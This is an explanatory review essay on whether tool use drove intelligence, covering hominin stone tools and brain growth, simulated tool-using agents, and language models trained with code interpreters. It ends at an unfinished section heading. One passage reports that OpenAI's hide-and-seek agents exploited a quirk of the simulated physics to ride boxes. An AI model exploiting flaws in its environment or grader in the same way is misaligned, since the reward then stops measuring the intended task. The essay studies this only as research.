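| 2.9 to 1.8 million | Oldowan flakes and cores | *Homo habilis*: about 500–800 |
| 1.8 million to 600,000 | Acheulean handaxes, alongside simpler tools | *Homo erectus* in Asia: commonly about 1,000 |
| After 600,000 | Late handaxes, carefully prepared cores, composite tools | Early Neanderthals: 1,241 on average; later Neanderthals and modern humans: typically 1,350–1,500 |

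Some late Neanderthals had brains of 1,600–1,700 cm³.

Toolmaking therefore began when brains were about the size of an ape's, or not much larger. It is less clear whether toolmaking predates the genus *Homo*, which appeared about 2.8 million years ago, within the range of dates for the Nyayanga tools. Braun and colleagues say the deposits are too patchy to show whether regular flake-making and *Homo* arose together.

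The oldest tools archaeologists have found are also unlikely to be the first ever made. At Namorotukunan, rivers began to carry suitable cobbles only about 2.7 million years ago, so the lack of older tools there may reflect a lack of stone. Any wooden tools would have rotted.

Stone toolmaking began among small-brained hominins (humans and their extinct relatives since the split from chimpanzees), whether the Lomekwi 3 and Oldowan tools belong to one tradition or two. Braun and colleagues regard the Lomekwi 3 technology as distinct from the Oldowan. *A continuous record of early human stone tool production* argues from the spacing of dated sites that the two belong to one cultural process. If so, hominins had made stone tools for half a million years before *Homo* appeared. If the two traditions were separate, toolmaking arose more than once.

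### Small brains and unchanging tools

Early stone tools may have required no more than an ape's intelligence and a great deal of practice. *The evolution of hierarchically structured communication* concludes that Oldowan tools probably don't indicate a mental advance, because making one takes little more than hitting two suitable stones together, and orangutans can do it without training if they have the right materials. Braun and colleagues credit the toolmakers with more skill, because they chose their stone carefully and struck it at angles that worked. But these toolmakers turned their cores less often than later ones did, which suggests that they had not mastered some of the finer skills.

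Oldowan tools showed no steady improvement for over a million years, while brains grew. This is a problem for Washburn's feedback argument. Supporters can reply that the shape of a stone doesn't show how well its owner used it. Early toolmakers might have used a flake to scrape scraps from a carcass, and later ones might have used the same kind of flake to butcher a fresh one. Selection might also have favoured individuals who learned the same technique sooner. These replies are reasonable, but they make the tools themselves poor evidence for the feedback.

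Two small-brained species from much later also show that brain size and technology did not always advance together. *Homo floresiensis*, which stood about a metre tall and lived on the Indonesian island of Flores, had a brain of around 430 cm³, yet made sophisticated tools between about 100,000 and 50,000 years ago. *Homo naledi*, from South Africa, had a brain of 465–610 cm³ and lived at the same time as the Neanderthals. It is weaker evidence unless archaeologists can link particular tools to it.

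Some researchers think *H. floresiensis* descended from *H. erectus* and became smaller on the island of Flores. If they are right, its brain shrank by more than a third, but it kept making tools. A large brain may have been necessary to invent a technique but not to keep using it. Alternatively, a small brain that was organised differently may have been just as capable, in which case brain volume is a poor guide to its ability.

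### Growth within species

Brains could have grown over human evolution because larger-brained species replaced smaller-brained ones, with little change within each species, or because brains grew steadily within each species. In *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization*, Püschel, Nicholson and colleagues (2024) tried to distinguish between these possibilities. They collected 285 measurements of cranial capacity, the volume of the space inside the skull, covering about seven million years.

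Their method splits the date of each skull into the average date for its species and the skull's distance from that average. They treat body mass in the same way. Leaving out the terms for shared ancestry and for differences between species in their rate of growth, the model is

log *C* = *a* + *b*₁*M*<sub>species</sub> + *b*₂(*M* − *M*<sub>species</sub>) + *c*₁*T*<sub>species</sub> + *c*₂(*T* − *T*<sub>species</sub>)

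Here *C* is cranial capacity, *M* is body mass, *T* is time, and the subscript marks a species average. The trend should appear in *c*₁ if larger-brained species simply replaced smaller-brained ones, and in *c*₂ if brains grew within species.

Püschel and colleagues found a clear trend in brain size within species and none between them after allowing for body mass. Species with larger bodies had larger brains. The researchers suggest that increases in body size when new species formed preserved earlier species' gains. They repeated the analysis 1,000 times with different plausible dates, family trees and species labels. They also found that *H. naledi* and *H. floresiensis* barely affected the result.

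Body mass is the weakest part of the data. For 184 of the 285 skulls, there was no estimate for the same individual, so Püschel and colleagues drew one at random from the range for the species, taking date and region into account where they had enough fossils. Random values tend to hide any link between brain size and body mass within a species. Growth in body size could therefore account for some of the apparent growth in relative brain size, although living primates also show only a weak link within species.

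Researchers disagree about whether the fossils show gradual brain growth. *Endocranial volumes and human evolution*, a 2023 review, describes long periods in which brains stayed the same size, both within regions and across the Old World. Part of the disagreement is about which fossils belong to which species. Both accounts can be partly right, because brain size can increase on average while staying the same for long periods in particular places.

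Brain growth also seems to have sped up. In the analysis by Püschel and colleagues, the later a species lived, the faster its brain size tended to increase, with a correlation of 0.74. *Quantitative uniqueness of human brain evolution revealed through phylogenetic comparative analysis* also favours a model in which brains grew larger at an accelerating rate. This model fits far better than random drift, but only slightly better than a model with acceleration and no consistent direction.

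Püschel and colleagues point out that feedback would be expected to produce an accelerating trend. But they list sociality, culture, technology and language as possible factors in that feedback, and we can't tell from the skulls alone which were involved.

### When tools became too complex to invent alone

Stone tools also began to develop faster, but later. Paige and Perreault (2024), in *3.3 million years of stone tool complexity suggests that cumulative culture began*, studied when toolmakers started to rely on knowledge built up over generations. They counted the steps in each method of making stone tools and compared the counts with those for tools used by chimpanzees and other primates, experiments with people who had never made tools, and stones flaked at random. An individual working alone is unlikely to have invented a method with many more steps than these.

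ASU News' *ASU study points to origin of cumulative culture in human evolution* (2024) gives the results:

| Years ago | Steps in a toolmaking method | Compared with the baselines |
|---|---|---|
| 3.3 to 1.8 million | 1–6 | Within their range |
| 1.8 million to 600,000 | 4–7 | Overlapping and slightly above |
| After 600,000 | 5–18 | Far above at the upper end |

The longest toolmaking methods more than doubled in length after 600,000 years ago, while the shortest hardly changed. Hearths date from the same broad period, as do logs shaped with hafted tools (stone blades fixed to handles). *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* adds that many late Acheulean and composite tools are hard or impossible for modern people to learn to make alone or just by watching. Hafting is especially difficult because it requires skilful use of an adhesive. Some form of teaching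 had probably become important by then.

The comparison is less informative about the earliest tools. The inexperienced people in the experiments had modern brains, about three times the size of an australopithecine's. They could manage a six-step method without instruction, but an australopithecine might not have been able to, so early toolmakers may have depended on one another more than the step counts suggest. *Complexity and technological evolution* also expresses doubt that any existing data set can properly test whether technology in general has grown more complex.

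Even so, the dates limit how much brain growth accumulated technology can explain. *Why did the human brain size evolve?* notes that *Homo heidelbergensis*, a large-brained species that came before the Neanderthals, had reached its typical brain size by about 600,000 years ago. If that size was close to the 1,241 cm³ of early Neanderthals, brains had already grown by about 790 cm³ since *Australopithecus* by the time complex methods became common. That is at least three-quarters of the total increase to modern size, which is 900–1,050 cm³.

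Simple tools could have contributed to that first and larger part of brain growth, but complex tools could have contributed only to the rest, unless their earlier forms were made of wood or have not yet been found. Complex tools also reflect what a whole community knows, so they are weak evidence of what any one toolmaker could have done alone.

### What a larger brain had to repay

Brain tissue uses about ten times as much energy per kilogram as most of the body. At the rate used in recent models, 313 megajoules per kilogram a year, an adult with a 1.3 kg brain needs about 175 kilocalories a day more than one with a 0.45 kg brain. McElreath (2018), in *Sizing up human brain evolution*, points out that giving priority to brain growth also keeps human children smaller, more vulnerable and less productive for longer.

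González-Forero and Gardner (2018), in *Inference of ecological and social drivers of human brain-size evolution*, calculated the conditions in which such a brain would be worth growing. In their model, each female divides her energy between her brain, her reproductive tissue and the rest of her body. Part of the brain's energy goes into learning and remembering skills, which later bring in more energy. She uses them on four kinds of challenge:

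- ecological, such as finding or processing food alone
- cooperative, such as foraging with a partner
- competitive between individuals, such as outsmarting a rival
- competitive between groups, in which one pair tries to outsmart another

The model mentioned earlier best reproduces modern brain and body size when 60% of the challenges a female faces in getting energy are ecological, 30% are cooperative and 10% involve competition between groups. These percentages don't mean that ecology caused 60% of brain growth. They also don't measure how much tools mattered, because cracking a nut with a stone and remembering where fruit grows both count as ecological.

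In the model, more ecological challenges lead to larger brains, while cooperation leads to smaller ones because an individual can rely on her partner's skills and spend less energy on her own brain. Competition sets off arms races, but the resulting brains use too much energy to persist at human size. Ecological challenges alone don't produce modern human brain and body sizes. Learning must also continue to benefit individuals who are already skilled, which might happen if their group has accumulated knowledge that they can keep acquiring. The model doesn't simulate culture, however, so the role of accumulated knowledge is an interpretation of one of its curves.

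The model assumes that females reproduce without males and that their chance of surviving each year is fixed. It treats learning and memory as part of the brain's energy use, which makes adult skill proportional to brain mass as long as skill levels off in adulthood. Of the model's 26 parameters, researchers estimated 13 from data and chose eight by hand. They fitted the three that set the shares of challenges and partly fitted the two that govern the returns from learning. Matching a species' adult brain and body size is therefore a weak test of the model, since researchers can adjust the three shares alone to fit those two measurements.

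The model's other predictions are better tests of it, and the results are mixed. It predicts a long childhood and an adolescence at roughly the right ages. It also places the change in the returns from learning between *H. erectus* and *H. heidelbergensis*, which agrees with Paige and Perreault's date for complex tools, even though the model was not fitted to the tool record. But it predicts that Neanderthals reach full brain size far too early, and its predicted brain mass for *H. habilis* swings between 400 and almost 1,000 grams before settling.

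### Brain growth without direct selection

González-Forero (2024), in *Evolutionary–developmental (evo-devo) dynamics of hominin brain size*, used the same model to follow evolution step by step. He started with australopithecine conditions, then switched to the conditions that had best fitted modern humans. Brains immediately became about as large as those of *H. habilis*, only because the same genes now led to different growth. Adult brain size then evolved from about 0.6 kg to 1.3 kg.

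The surprising result is that this happened without any direct selection for brain size. Fertility in the model depends only on the mass of mature ovarian follicles, the structures that release eggs. Since survival is fixed, follicles are the only trait that directly affects reproductive success. The change in brain size at age *a* is proportional to

Σ<sub>*j*</sub> *L*<sub>*aj*</sub> × *s*<sub>*j*</sub>

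where *s*<sub>*j*</sub> is the strength of selection for more follicles at age *j*. The term *L*<sub>*aj*</sub> measures how far inherited differences in brain size at age *a* go together with differences in follicles at age *j*. If every *L* is zero, the brain doesn't evolve, however strong the selection on follicles. In the model, difficult ecological challenges and lasting returns from learning make *L* positive for follicles late in development, and the brain grows as a result.

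This result is weaker evidence against the idea that tools selected for intelligence than it may suggest, because it concerns only direct selection. Suppose a larger brain makes a female better at opening nuts, and the extra energy lets her produce more eggs. Most people would say that selection favoured her brain, but in González-Forero's terms, selection acts directly only on the follicles, and the brain's advantage is indirect. When he included such indirect effects, larger brains were at first an advantage. A tool that brought in more food could have favoured larger brains in this way.

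The result shows that large brains could have evolved even if intelligence never directly saved anyone's life. Because the model fixes survival in advance, it can't test whether intelligence did save lives, and it leaves out Washburn's suggestion that early humans defended themselves with weapons.

The outcome also depends on the ancestors evolution starts from. With one alternative starting point, the conditions that otherwise produce a human-sized brain make the brain disappear. González-Forero accepts that the work shows why human brains could have evolved but does not establish why they did.

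### What living toolmakers can show

Experiments with living people can show what a toolmaking technique requires. In *The Manipulative Complexity of Lower Paleolithic Stone Toolmaking*, Faisal, Stout and colleagues (2010) used a sensor glove to record the joint angles of an expert's hand as he made Oldowan and Acheulean tools. Such measurements help researchers interpret the differences in brain activity that scans have found between the two techniques. However, the study measured only one expert, who had a modern hand and brain.

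*How Prediction Based on Sequence Detection in the Cerebellum* describes related work by Stout and the neuroscientist Erin Hecht on how the mental and social demands of toolmaking might have led to cumulative culture, especially from about 700,000 years ago. Researchers can study those demands by scanning beginners' brains before and after training. The scans can show which parts of the brain respond to practice, but not that toolmaking caused those parts to evolve.

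The standard equation for the response to selection makes the difference clear:

*R* = *h*²*S*

*R* is the change in a trait's average from one generation to the next. *S* is the difference between the average of those who become parents, weighted by their number of children, and the average of the whole population. *h*² is heritability, the share of the variation that offspring reliably inherit. Suppose practice enlarges some brain region by 5% in everyone who learns to make handaxes. Their children still start with a region of the original size, so *R* is zero. Now suppose the region's size varies before anyone has practised, and parents' regions average 2% larger than the population's because better toolmakers raise more children. If *h*² is 0.5, the region will average 1% larger in the next generation.

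A training study measures none of the quantities in this equation. It could still identify a brain region worth investigating, but that region might have evolved for something else, as might the regions seen in scans of toolmakers. If practice alone gave everyone the skill, selection for an inborn aptitude would also be weaker.

### Which causal orders fit the dates

The dates support Washburn's view that hominins didn't need a large brain to make stone tools. Tool use could still have begun as a by-product of intelligence, because an ape's intelligence may have been enough to make the first flakes.

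Stone tools could have driven brain growth, because they came early enough, they gave hominins access to meat and marrow, and there was time for a small advantage to add up. But nobody has shown that better toolmakers had more surviving children. Tools also went long periods without improving, so any feedback between tools and brains must have worked through how hominins used their tools or learned to make them.

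Another factor that favoured both tools and larger brains would produce the same dates. At Namorotukunan, estimated rainfall fell from as much as 855 millimetres a year to under 300 around the time the tools appear, and open country probably offered more food that hominins could reach only with tools. A harsher climate could have favoured toolmaking and intelligence separately. Lefebvre suggests that moving into new regions had a similar effect, because unfamiliar surroundings favour innovation.

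Whether tools or brains changed first is harder to establish for the last 600,000 years, because complex tools and the largest brains appeared at about the same time. Large brains may have made complex techniques possible, or a growing stock of techniques may have favored larger brains. The timing is also consistent with feedback between the two, or with a separate cause such as language.

Püschel and colleagues suggest adding variables such as climate to their model, and researchers could also add the complexity of local tools. If better tools led to larger brains, brains should have grown faster after tools improved, even when the climate stayed the same. If larger brains came first, tools should have improved after brains grew. The test would need many well-dated skulls and tools from the same regions, but very few such skulls exist from the period when toolmaking began.

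## Simulated agents that evolve or learn to use tools

Researchers can rerun a simulated history without the tools, which they can't do with fossils. The ideal experiment is still the one proposed to test the view that tools drove intelligence. Identical agents develop in matched worlds, one with usable tools and one without, and then face unfamiliar tasks with no tools. To keep the layouts the same, both worlds could contain the same sticks, boxes or ramps, with those in one world fixed to the ground.

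An experiment with simulated agents could show that they use tools, that their behaviour becomes more complex, or that their general ability rises. The first two findings don't establish the third, because an agent may learn an elaborate routine with sticks that fails as soon as someone rearranges the room.

### Joining sticks

In *Emergence of Tool Construction in an Articulated Limb*, Reams and Choe (2017) evolved small neural networks to control a simulated arm that had to touch a target. The hand automatically picked up any stick whose end it reached, and a second stick joined onto the first. The bare arm was 180 units long and each stick added 80, so a target 300 units away required both sticks.

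A network's score combined how close the hand came to the target, how fast it got there, how often it succeeded and how often it picked up the right number of sticks. Reams and Choe ran evolution four times in each of five worlds, with 100 networks and 100 generations per run. Their algorithm lets networks grow new neurons and connections, and it shields new structures from competition for a while so that half-finished improvements aren't eliminated. They then tested the best networks on several layouts of sticks.

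| Sticks during evolution | Performance of the best networks |
|---|---|
| One, within reach | Could join two sticks, although they had never had two |
| Two, sometimes placed so that the target was unreachable | Worst in every test |
| Two, where taking the wrong one first could put the other out of reach | Fairly good at choosing which to take first |
| Two, one of them always beyond the bare arm | Good at distant targets, but often missed near ones |
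| Two, placed so that taking one never put the other out of reach | Best in every test |

Networks that evolved with two sticks could therefore do better or worse than those that evolved with one, depending on where the second stick lay. The best networks also did better than chance on a test that required taking a particular stick first, which they had never had to do while evolving. This is a small case of transfer, but only from one stick problem to another.

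The best networks also stayed fairly simple, while those from the world with unreachable targets grew more connections and did worst. This result compares only loosely with brains, because the score did not penalize size. Every world contained at least one stick, so the experiment can't show whether having sticks improved arm control in general.

### Crossing a river

Robinson, Ellis and Channon (2007), in *Neuroevolution of Agents Capable of Reactive and Deliberative Behaviours*, evolved agents that had to cross a river to reach a reward. An agent could pick up a stone and drop it in the water, which turned that grid cell into dry ground. It died if it stepped into the river or onto a trap, and it earned nothing for collecting stones. Some biologists would class a bridge as construction, like a nest, rather than tool use, but the stones are at least an outside resource.

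When the river was two cells wide from the start, none of the 250 agents reached the reward, so there were no successful agents to select. Robinson and colleagues then tested each agent on three maps: one with a finished bridge, one with a river one cell wide and one with a river two cells wide. Each contest compared three agents and replaced the worst with offspring of the other two. Over 15 runs, the populations mastered the map with the finished bridge after 5,700 contests on average and the two river maps after about 99,000.

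The fastest run mastered the rivers in 13,000 contests and the slowest needed almost 438,000. Behaviour hardly changed until chance produced an agent that could build. The easier maps made evolution possible, but it was still difficult because most of the steps towards building a bridge brought no reward. Some agents got across the narrow river by repeatedly throwing in stones without any plan, but this did not work on the wider river.

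Finally, Robinson and colleagues used a new map with a still wider river and a wall of traps that moved in front of the half-built bridge. The agent continued building in another direction and got across. But the researchers had designed the navigation system that let it change course. The evolved network only chose what to seek, what to avoid and when to pick up or drop a stone, based on what the agent was standing on and whether it was already carrying one. The test shows that a simple evolved rule worked on a new map, but it is only weak evidence that the agents evolved the ability to plan. According to *Evolutionary Agent Based Models via Principled Simplification*, other researchers have since used the task to study social learning, imitation and three-dimensional worlds.

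### Skill with one set of tools

Agents that learn by reward can also become versatile with tools. Nguyen and Choe (2020), in *Emergence of Different Modes of Tool Use*, trained a simulated arm to drag an object towards itself with a tool. The arm succeeded in 62% of attempts with a T-shaped tool, 50% with an L-shaped tool and 45% with a straight one. With the straight tool, it usually made a wide sweep and sometimes hit the object like a ball. When the L-shaped tool pointed the wrong way, the arm usually moved the tool around to the far side of a distant object, but pulled a nearer object down with the shaft.

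Nobody had programmed these techniques, but the reward included credit for each step from reaching the tool to touching the object with it, and the tests used the same tools as the training. The experiment therefore shows varied tool use but did not test anything broader.

*Reasoning and Generalization in RL* (Wenke, Saunders and colleagues, 2019) tested whether agents that had learned to use a tool could still do so when the task was altered. The task was a grid version of the trap tube, in which an agent has to push food out of a tube with a tool while avoiding a trap. Only agents with an extra reward for curiosity learned the basic task, and they did so in all five runs. These agents then failed whenever Wenke and colleagues changed the objects' positions or colours, or made the tool look like another object.

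These agents had practised on a single layout, so they could succeed by memorising a sequence of moves. Wenke and colleagues therefore trained others on layouts that combined all three changes. At their best, the curious agents solved 24% of these layouts on average, but none of the layouts that differed from the basic task only in colour. They might have done better with more computing power. Still, an agent can evidently learn to use a tool without learning much that it can apply elsewhere.

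### Hide-and-seek

In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI trained agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated space with walls, boxes and ramps. Each side had one to three players. Agents could move, grab objects and lock them in place, and only the team that locked an object could unlock it. At each moment, the hiders earned 1 point if all of them were out of sight and lost 1 point if a seeker could see any of them. The seekers received the opposite reward. Any agent that strayed too far from the play area lost 10 points.

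Each game lasted 240 steps. For the first 40%, the seekers couldn't move and nobody scored, which gave the hiders time to prepare. Neither team earned anything for touching a box or a ramp. The agents improved by playing against copies of themselves, and new strategies appeared in six stages.

| Stage | New strategy | Games played |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Seekers chase and hiders run away | From early on |
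| 2 | Hiders build a shelter from boxes and lock it | About 25 million |
| 3 | Seekers bring a ramp and jump into the shelter | About 100 million |
| 4 | Hiders take the ramps to the edge of the area and lock them | About 110 million |
| 5 | Seekers use a locked ramp to climb onto a box, then ride the box to the shelter | About 380 million |
| 6 | Hiders lock every box before they build | Later |

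Baker and colleagues expected the fourth stage to be the last. Riding a box works only because the simulator lets an agent push itself along while standing on the box it is holding. So part of the growing complexity came from agents exploiting a quirk of the simulated physics.

The number of stages depended on how much the world varied. All six appeared even with one player on each side and seven boxes of fixed shapes, as long as the walls and rooms changed from game to game. Without walls, only four appeared, and only two when each side also had a single player. Players in the simplest worlds never learned to use the available ramps. This fits the view that the effect of tools depends on variety. But the experiment varied the world and never removed the tools, so it measured the conditions for tool use rather than its effect on ability.

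### The five transfer tests

Baker and colleagues used five further tasks to find out whether the agents had learned anything general:

- **Object counting:** the agent watches six boxes slide behind a wall and has to say how many went left and how many went right.
- **Lock and return:** it finds a box in a set of rooms, locks it and goes back to where it started.
- **Sequential lock:** it locks four boxes in an order that it has to discover, using ramps to get between rooms.
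- **Construction from a blueprint:** it puts a box on each marked spot.
- **Shelter construction:** it builds a shelter around a cylinder.

They compared networks trained on hide-and-seek with untrained networks and with networks trained to seek out rare situations. For four of the tasks, they then trained all the networks on the task itself. For object counting, they kept the networks fixed and trained only an added output layer to extract the answer.

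The hide-and-seek networks did slightly better than both the untrained networks and the networks trained to explore on the lock-and-return, sequential-lock and blueprint tasks. On object counting, they did slightly worse than the networks trained to explore. On shelter construction, they learned slightly more slowly than the untrained networks and reached the same final score, even though they had built shelters in hundreds of millions of games. Baker and colleagues suggest that the agents' skills were too entangled in their networks to be reused easily.

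Baker and colleagues also gave the same tests to networks saved at each of the six stages, a comparison that is more useful for judging the effect of tools. Performance on lock and return improved at every stage, and networks from the sixth did 20% better than networks from the first. In the tasks that tested how well agents handled objects, networks from the first stage, before any tool use, did about as well as the rest.

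The results for object counting were the opposite of those for lock and return. First-stage networks did much better than any others, and later networks lost the ability. Object counting was also the only one of the five tests in which the agent didn't handle any objects, so it comes closest to measuring unaided ability, and its results give no sign that tool use helped.

The improvement in memory is evidence of transfer, but it has other possible causes. Networks from the sixth stage had played hundreds of millions more games than those from the first, against much stronger opponents. The game also requires agents to remember where an opponent went behind a wall, whether or not there are boxes to move. To separate these causes, Baker and colleagues would have needed to compare them with agents that played for equally long in the same rooms but couldn't move the boxes and ramps.

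### After hide-and-seek

In *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021), Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, addressed general ability more directly. They trained agents in XLand, a very large set of games in three-dimensional worlds. A program generated the worlds, goals and other players. A goal might be to hold a purple sphere, see an opponent, or put a black pyramid near a yellow sphere. Players could carry objects, and some had a gadget that froze an object in place for five seconds.

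The training tasks changed as the agents improved. The system kept a task only if the agent seldom scored highly on it but could reliably beat a player that acted at random. There were five generations of agents, and each new generation began by imitating the best agent from the previous generation.

The final agent earned at least some reward on 95% of the tasks that Stooke and colleagues had kept out of training. The rest were impossible even for a person. The agent's median score, measured against a fixed set of reference agents, rose from 79% after the second generation to 112% after the fifth. The score it exceeded on nine tasks out of ten rose from 23% to 82%. Part of this rise occurred because the first two generations trained mainly to explore, and only later ones trained to maximize their score.

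The agents also got better at both hiding and seeking in hide-and-seek, which was not among their training games. The game was partly familiar, because some training games rewarded a player for seeing an opponent who had a different goal.

In one test, an agent had to reach a pyramid on an upper floor with no ramp leading up to it, which could not happen in training. It threw objects about until a slab landed against the edge of the floor, then froze the slab in place and walked up it. Stooke and colleagues say that the throwing may have been a general habit of moving things around when nothing else works. But even if the agent hadn't set out to make a ramp, it was able to use a new kind of ramp once the slab had landed.

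XLand provides the clearest evidence in this group of studies that general ability rose, at least within a family of games that share the same physics and kinds of goal. It doesn't show how much tools contributed, because Stooke and colleagues never removed the movable objects. Variety and well-chosen difficulty mattered a great deal. Of the parts of the training method that the researchers did remove, choosing tasks to suit the agent had the largest effect. Without it, the score at the 10th percentile fell by about 65%.

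*AgentGarten* (2026) suggests that general knowledge can make tool use much easier to learn. It gave agents with broad prior knowledge a version of hide-and-seek with one hider and one seeker, and let them build "reflective playbooks" of strategy. The agents reached strategies like the shelters and ramps of OpenAI's original study without its tens of millions of practice games. This fits the view that tool use is a by-product of intelligence, because the agents could apply what they already knew, whereas OpenAI's agents had to discover everything by playing.

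### Robots and a collapsing bridge

Other simulations let agents live, breed and die without set tasks. *JaxLife* (Lu, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) put 128 evolving agents in a world with 32 programmable robots. The agents needed energy from the land to survive and reproduce. Each offspring received a slightly altered copy of its parent's neural network.

The robots didn't evolve or use energy, and they acted several times for each action by an agent. Any message from an agent changed a robot's program. Lu and colleagues used hand-built examples to show that robots could carry agents, patrol or make the soil more fertile. They also proved that, with unlimited space, the robots could perform any computation. Agents that evolved to use the robots would therefore have tools far more powerful than a stick.

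The agents made some use of the robots. At one point the agents formed a diagonal strip of fertile land, which Lu and colleagues call a bridge, and travelled along it. Robots moved along the same diagonals and helped to enrich the soil, and energy use rose sharply. Later the bridge collapsed and energy use fell.

The timing suggests that the robots helped, but agents could also enrich the soil themselves, and Lu and colleagues did not run the same world without working robots. Energy use also measures assisted ability at most, because the population could obtain more energy from its surroundings through better behaviour, better soil or useful robots. Nobody tested whether agents from the period of the bridge could solve unfamiliar problems better than their ancestors.

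Larger populations didn't always help. With 256 agents, energy use rose and fell sharply as the agents exhausted their main source of food, and the agents paid almost no attention to one another's messages. In smaller populations, messages influenced behaviour more over time. Lu and colleagues warn that results can differ wildly with the starting conditions, so a single rise and collapse could easily be an accident of one run. They propose disabling parts of the simulation to see what difference each part makes.

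### Sixty thousand agents without tools

In *The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments*, Bejjani, Van Amburg and colleagues (2025) simulated populations of more than 60,000 agents on maps of up to a million cells. The agents needed water, energy and biomass, which they used to make offspring. They could eat, move, attack and reproduce, but had no objects to use as tools. Their networks had no memory, so each action depended only on what the agent sensed at that moment.

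Bejjani and colleagues gave some populations a compass and otherwise kept the world the same. On a map with sea on one side, agents without a compass wandered onto the beach, couldn't find their way back and died there. In one run, these deaths gradually moved almost all the biomass onto land, and the population died out. Agents with a compass learned to travel inland, eat the biomass there and return to the water. On the largest map, this behaviour appeared in all four runs with a compass and in one of four without.

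A similar test compared sighted and blind agents in an ocean world. The sighted agents moved less, ate more and had larger and steadier populations. They also attacked less often, and about three-quarters of their attacks killed another agent.

The compass and eyes here are parts of the agents' bodies, so these results concern senses, like the earlier experiments in which a learner could see paths or landmarks. The design is still closer to the ideal than those of most tool studies, because it compares populations with and without a single aid. But Bejjani and colleagues measured foraging and attacks in the worlds where the agents had evolved, and did not take the last step of removing the compass to see what the agents could do without it.

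### Agents that learned to farm

*Emergence of Agriculture in an Artificial Society of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Hamon, Sánchez-Fibla and colleagues, 2026) studied when agents start to cultivate food instead of gathering it. The simulated world had a nutritious but rare plant, a useless weed that crowded it out, and a wild plant that gave little food but needed no care. Agents could carry water and seeds, remove weeds and harvest plants. Carrying water to a crop fits a broad definition of tool use, because the agent moves a loose material to change something else.

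Farming appeared only when wild food was scarce and the agents gave enough weight to future rewards. A reward *k* steps ahead has weight *γ*<sup>*k*</sup>, where *γ* is a number between 0 and 1 that the researchers set. A year, made up of one summer and one winter, lasts 40 steps. With *γ* = 0.999, the value used in the successful case, a reward one year away keeps 96% of its value. If *γ* were 0.9, it would keep only 1.5%, and watering a crop would hardly ever seem worthwhile.

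In the successful runs, agents removed weeds in summer, spread seeds and water in winter, and travelled less as the crop grew. When Hamon and colleagues made wild food plentiful again, the agents kept farming. Agents that had plentiful wild food throughout training had little reason to try anything harder and mostly kept gathering it, even though farming could have earned them more.

Farming also failed in groups of more than about five, because some agents ate the crop without doing the work. It survived in larger groups when successful agents could pass on exact copies of their networks. Freeloaders could be copied too, but farming populations grew to as many as 32 agents, the limit, while others stayed small. This copying is closer to inheritance than to social learning, the term Hamon and colleagues use, because a newcomer receives everything its parent has learned without watching or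 practising.

The researchers measured the crop, the wild food eaten, watering, weeding and movement. These measurements show a large change in behaviour, but not that farming made the agents better at anything else. Foresight was a condition for farming in this experiment, but the researchers set the agents' concern for the future in advance, so farming could not select for more of it.

### Which outcomes the studies show

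| Study | Used tools or other objects? | More complex behaviour? | Higher general ability? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reams and Choe | Yes | Yes, joined sticks | Tested only with other stick layouts |
| Robinson and colleagues | Yes | Yes, built bridges | Tested only on another river |
| Nguyen and Choe | Yes | Yes, several techniques | Not tested |
| Wenke and colleagues | Yes | Little sign of it | No, failed on changed layouts |
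| Hide-and-seek | Yes | Yes, six stages | Slightly better on three of five tests |
| XLand | Yes | Yes | Yes, within XLand |
| JaxLife | Yes | Yes, for a time | Not tested |
| Bejjani and colleagues | No | Yes, long foraging trips | Not tested |
| Hamon and colleagues | Yes | Yes, seasonal farming | Not tested |

None of these studies compares the general ability of agents from matched worlds with and without usable tools. The hardest part of such a comparison would be making the tasks equally difficult for both groups. Simply fixing every object to the floor in one group's worlds would probably make its games easier, and the agents that could still move objects might then do better only because they had faced harder problems. XLand would be a good place for the comparison because its rule for selecting tasks could choose ones that keep the two groups' success rates equal. The groups would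 also need equally strong opponents and equally varied worlds.

The final tests should require agents to find a route, remember a location or follow an opponent in new worlds without movable objects, because tests with boxes would favour the agents that had practised moving them. If the agents that had used tools did worse, that would suggest that learning to handle objects had displaced other skills, as may have happened with object counting in hide-and-seek.

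The experiment would also need more runs than most of these studies had. With three runs in each group, as in most of the hide-and-seek tests, every run in one group would outscore every run in the other 10% of the time by chance. With five, this would happen less than 1% of the time.

An evolutionary version could use JaxLife, with robots that ignore the agents' messages in half the runs. It would have to let the size of the agents' networks evolve and make larger networks use more energy. Selection could then reduce the agents' unaided ability as well as increase it. Researchers cannot observe this if they fix network size in advance.

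## Language models trained with tools and tested without them

An experimenter can test a language model's unaided ability by switching off its tools and asking the same questions again. A common tool is a code interpreter, which runs the programs a model writes and returns their output. In tool-integrated reasoning, a model calls such a tool partway through its reasoning, reads the result and continues.

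### A counting problem solved with code

*Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning* (Lin and Xu, 2025) shows a model solving a competition problem this way. A polygon has *m* sides of length *a* and *n* sides of a different length *b*, and its corners all lie on a circle of radius *a* + *b*. The task is to count the pairs (*m*, *n*), with neither number above 100, for which such a polygon can exist.

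1. The model reasons in words that the sides must go exactly once round the circle. With *x* = *a*/(*a* + *b*), this gives the equation *m* arcsin(*x*/2) + *n* arcsin((1 − *x*)/2) = π.
2. It finds no way to solve the equation by algebra, so it writes a short program. For each of the 10,000 pairs, the program checks whether the left side passes through π as *x* goes from 0 to 1.
3. The interpreter runs the program and returns 940.
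4. The model reads this number and gives it as the answer.

During training, a correct final answer earns a reward, which also reinforces the decision to write a program.

The problem also has a short solution that doesn't use code. When *a* is tiny, each *b* side is almost as long as the radius, and six chords as long as the radius go exactly once round a circle. When *b* is tiny, the same is true of the *a* sides. A polygon therefore exists only if one of the two numbers is below six and the other is above six, which gives 2 × 5 × 94 = 940 pairs. A grader that checks only the final answer rewards both solutions equally, although only this one shows why there are 940 pairs.

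### Four combinations of training and testing

An experimenter can include or leave out tools in training, in testing or in both:

| | Tested with tools | Tested without tools |
|---|---|---|
| **Trained with tools** | Assisted ability after tool training | Unaided ability after tool training |
| **Trained without tools** | What access to a tool adds by itself | The baseline |

The baseline can be the starting model or a model given the same further training without tools. The choice matters because further training can raise scores even without tools. Suppose a model scores 50 at the start and 60 unaided after training with tools. If the same training without tools also brings it to 60, the tools added nothing to its unaided ability. If training without tools brings it to 65, training with tools reduced the gain by 5 points.

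### Why an interpreter extends what a model can do

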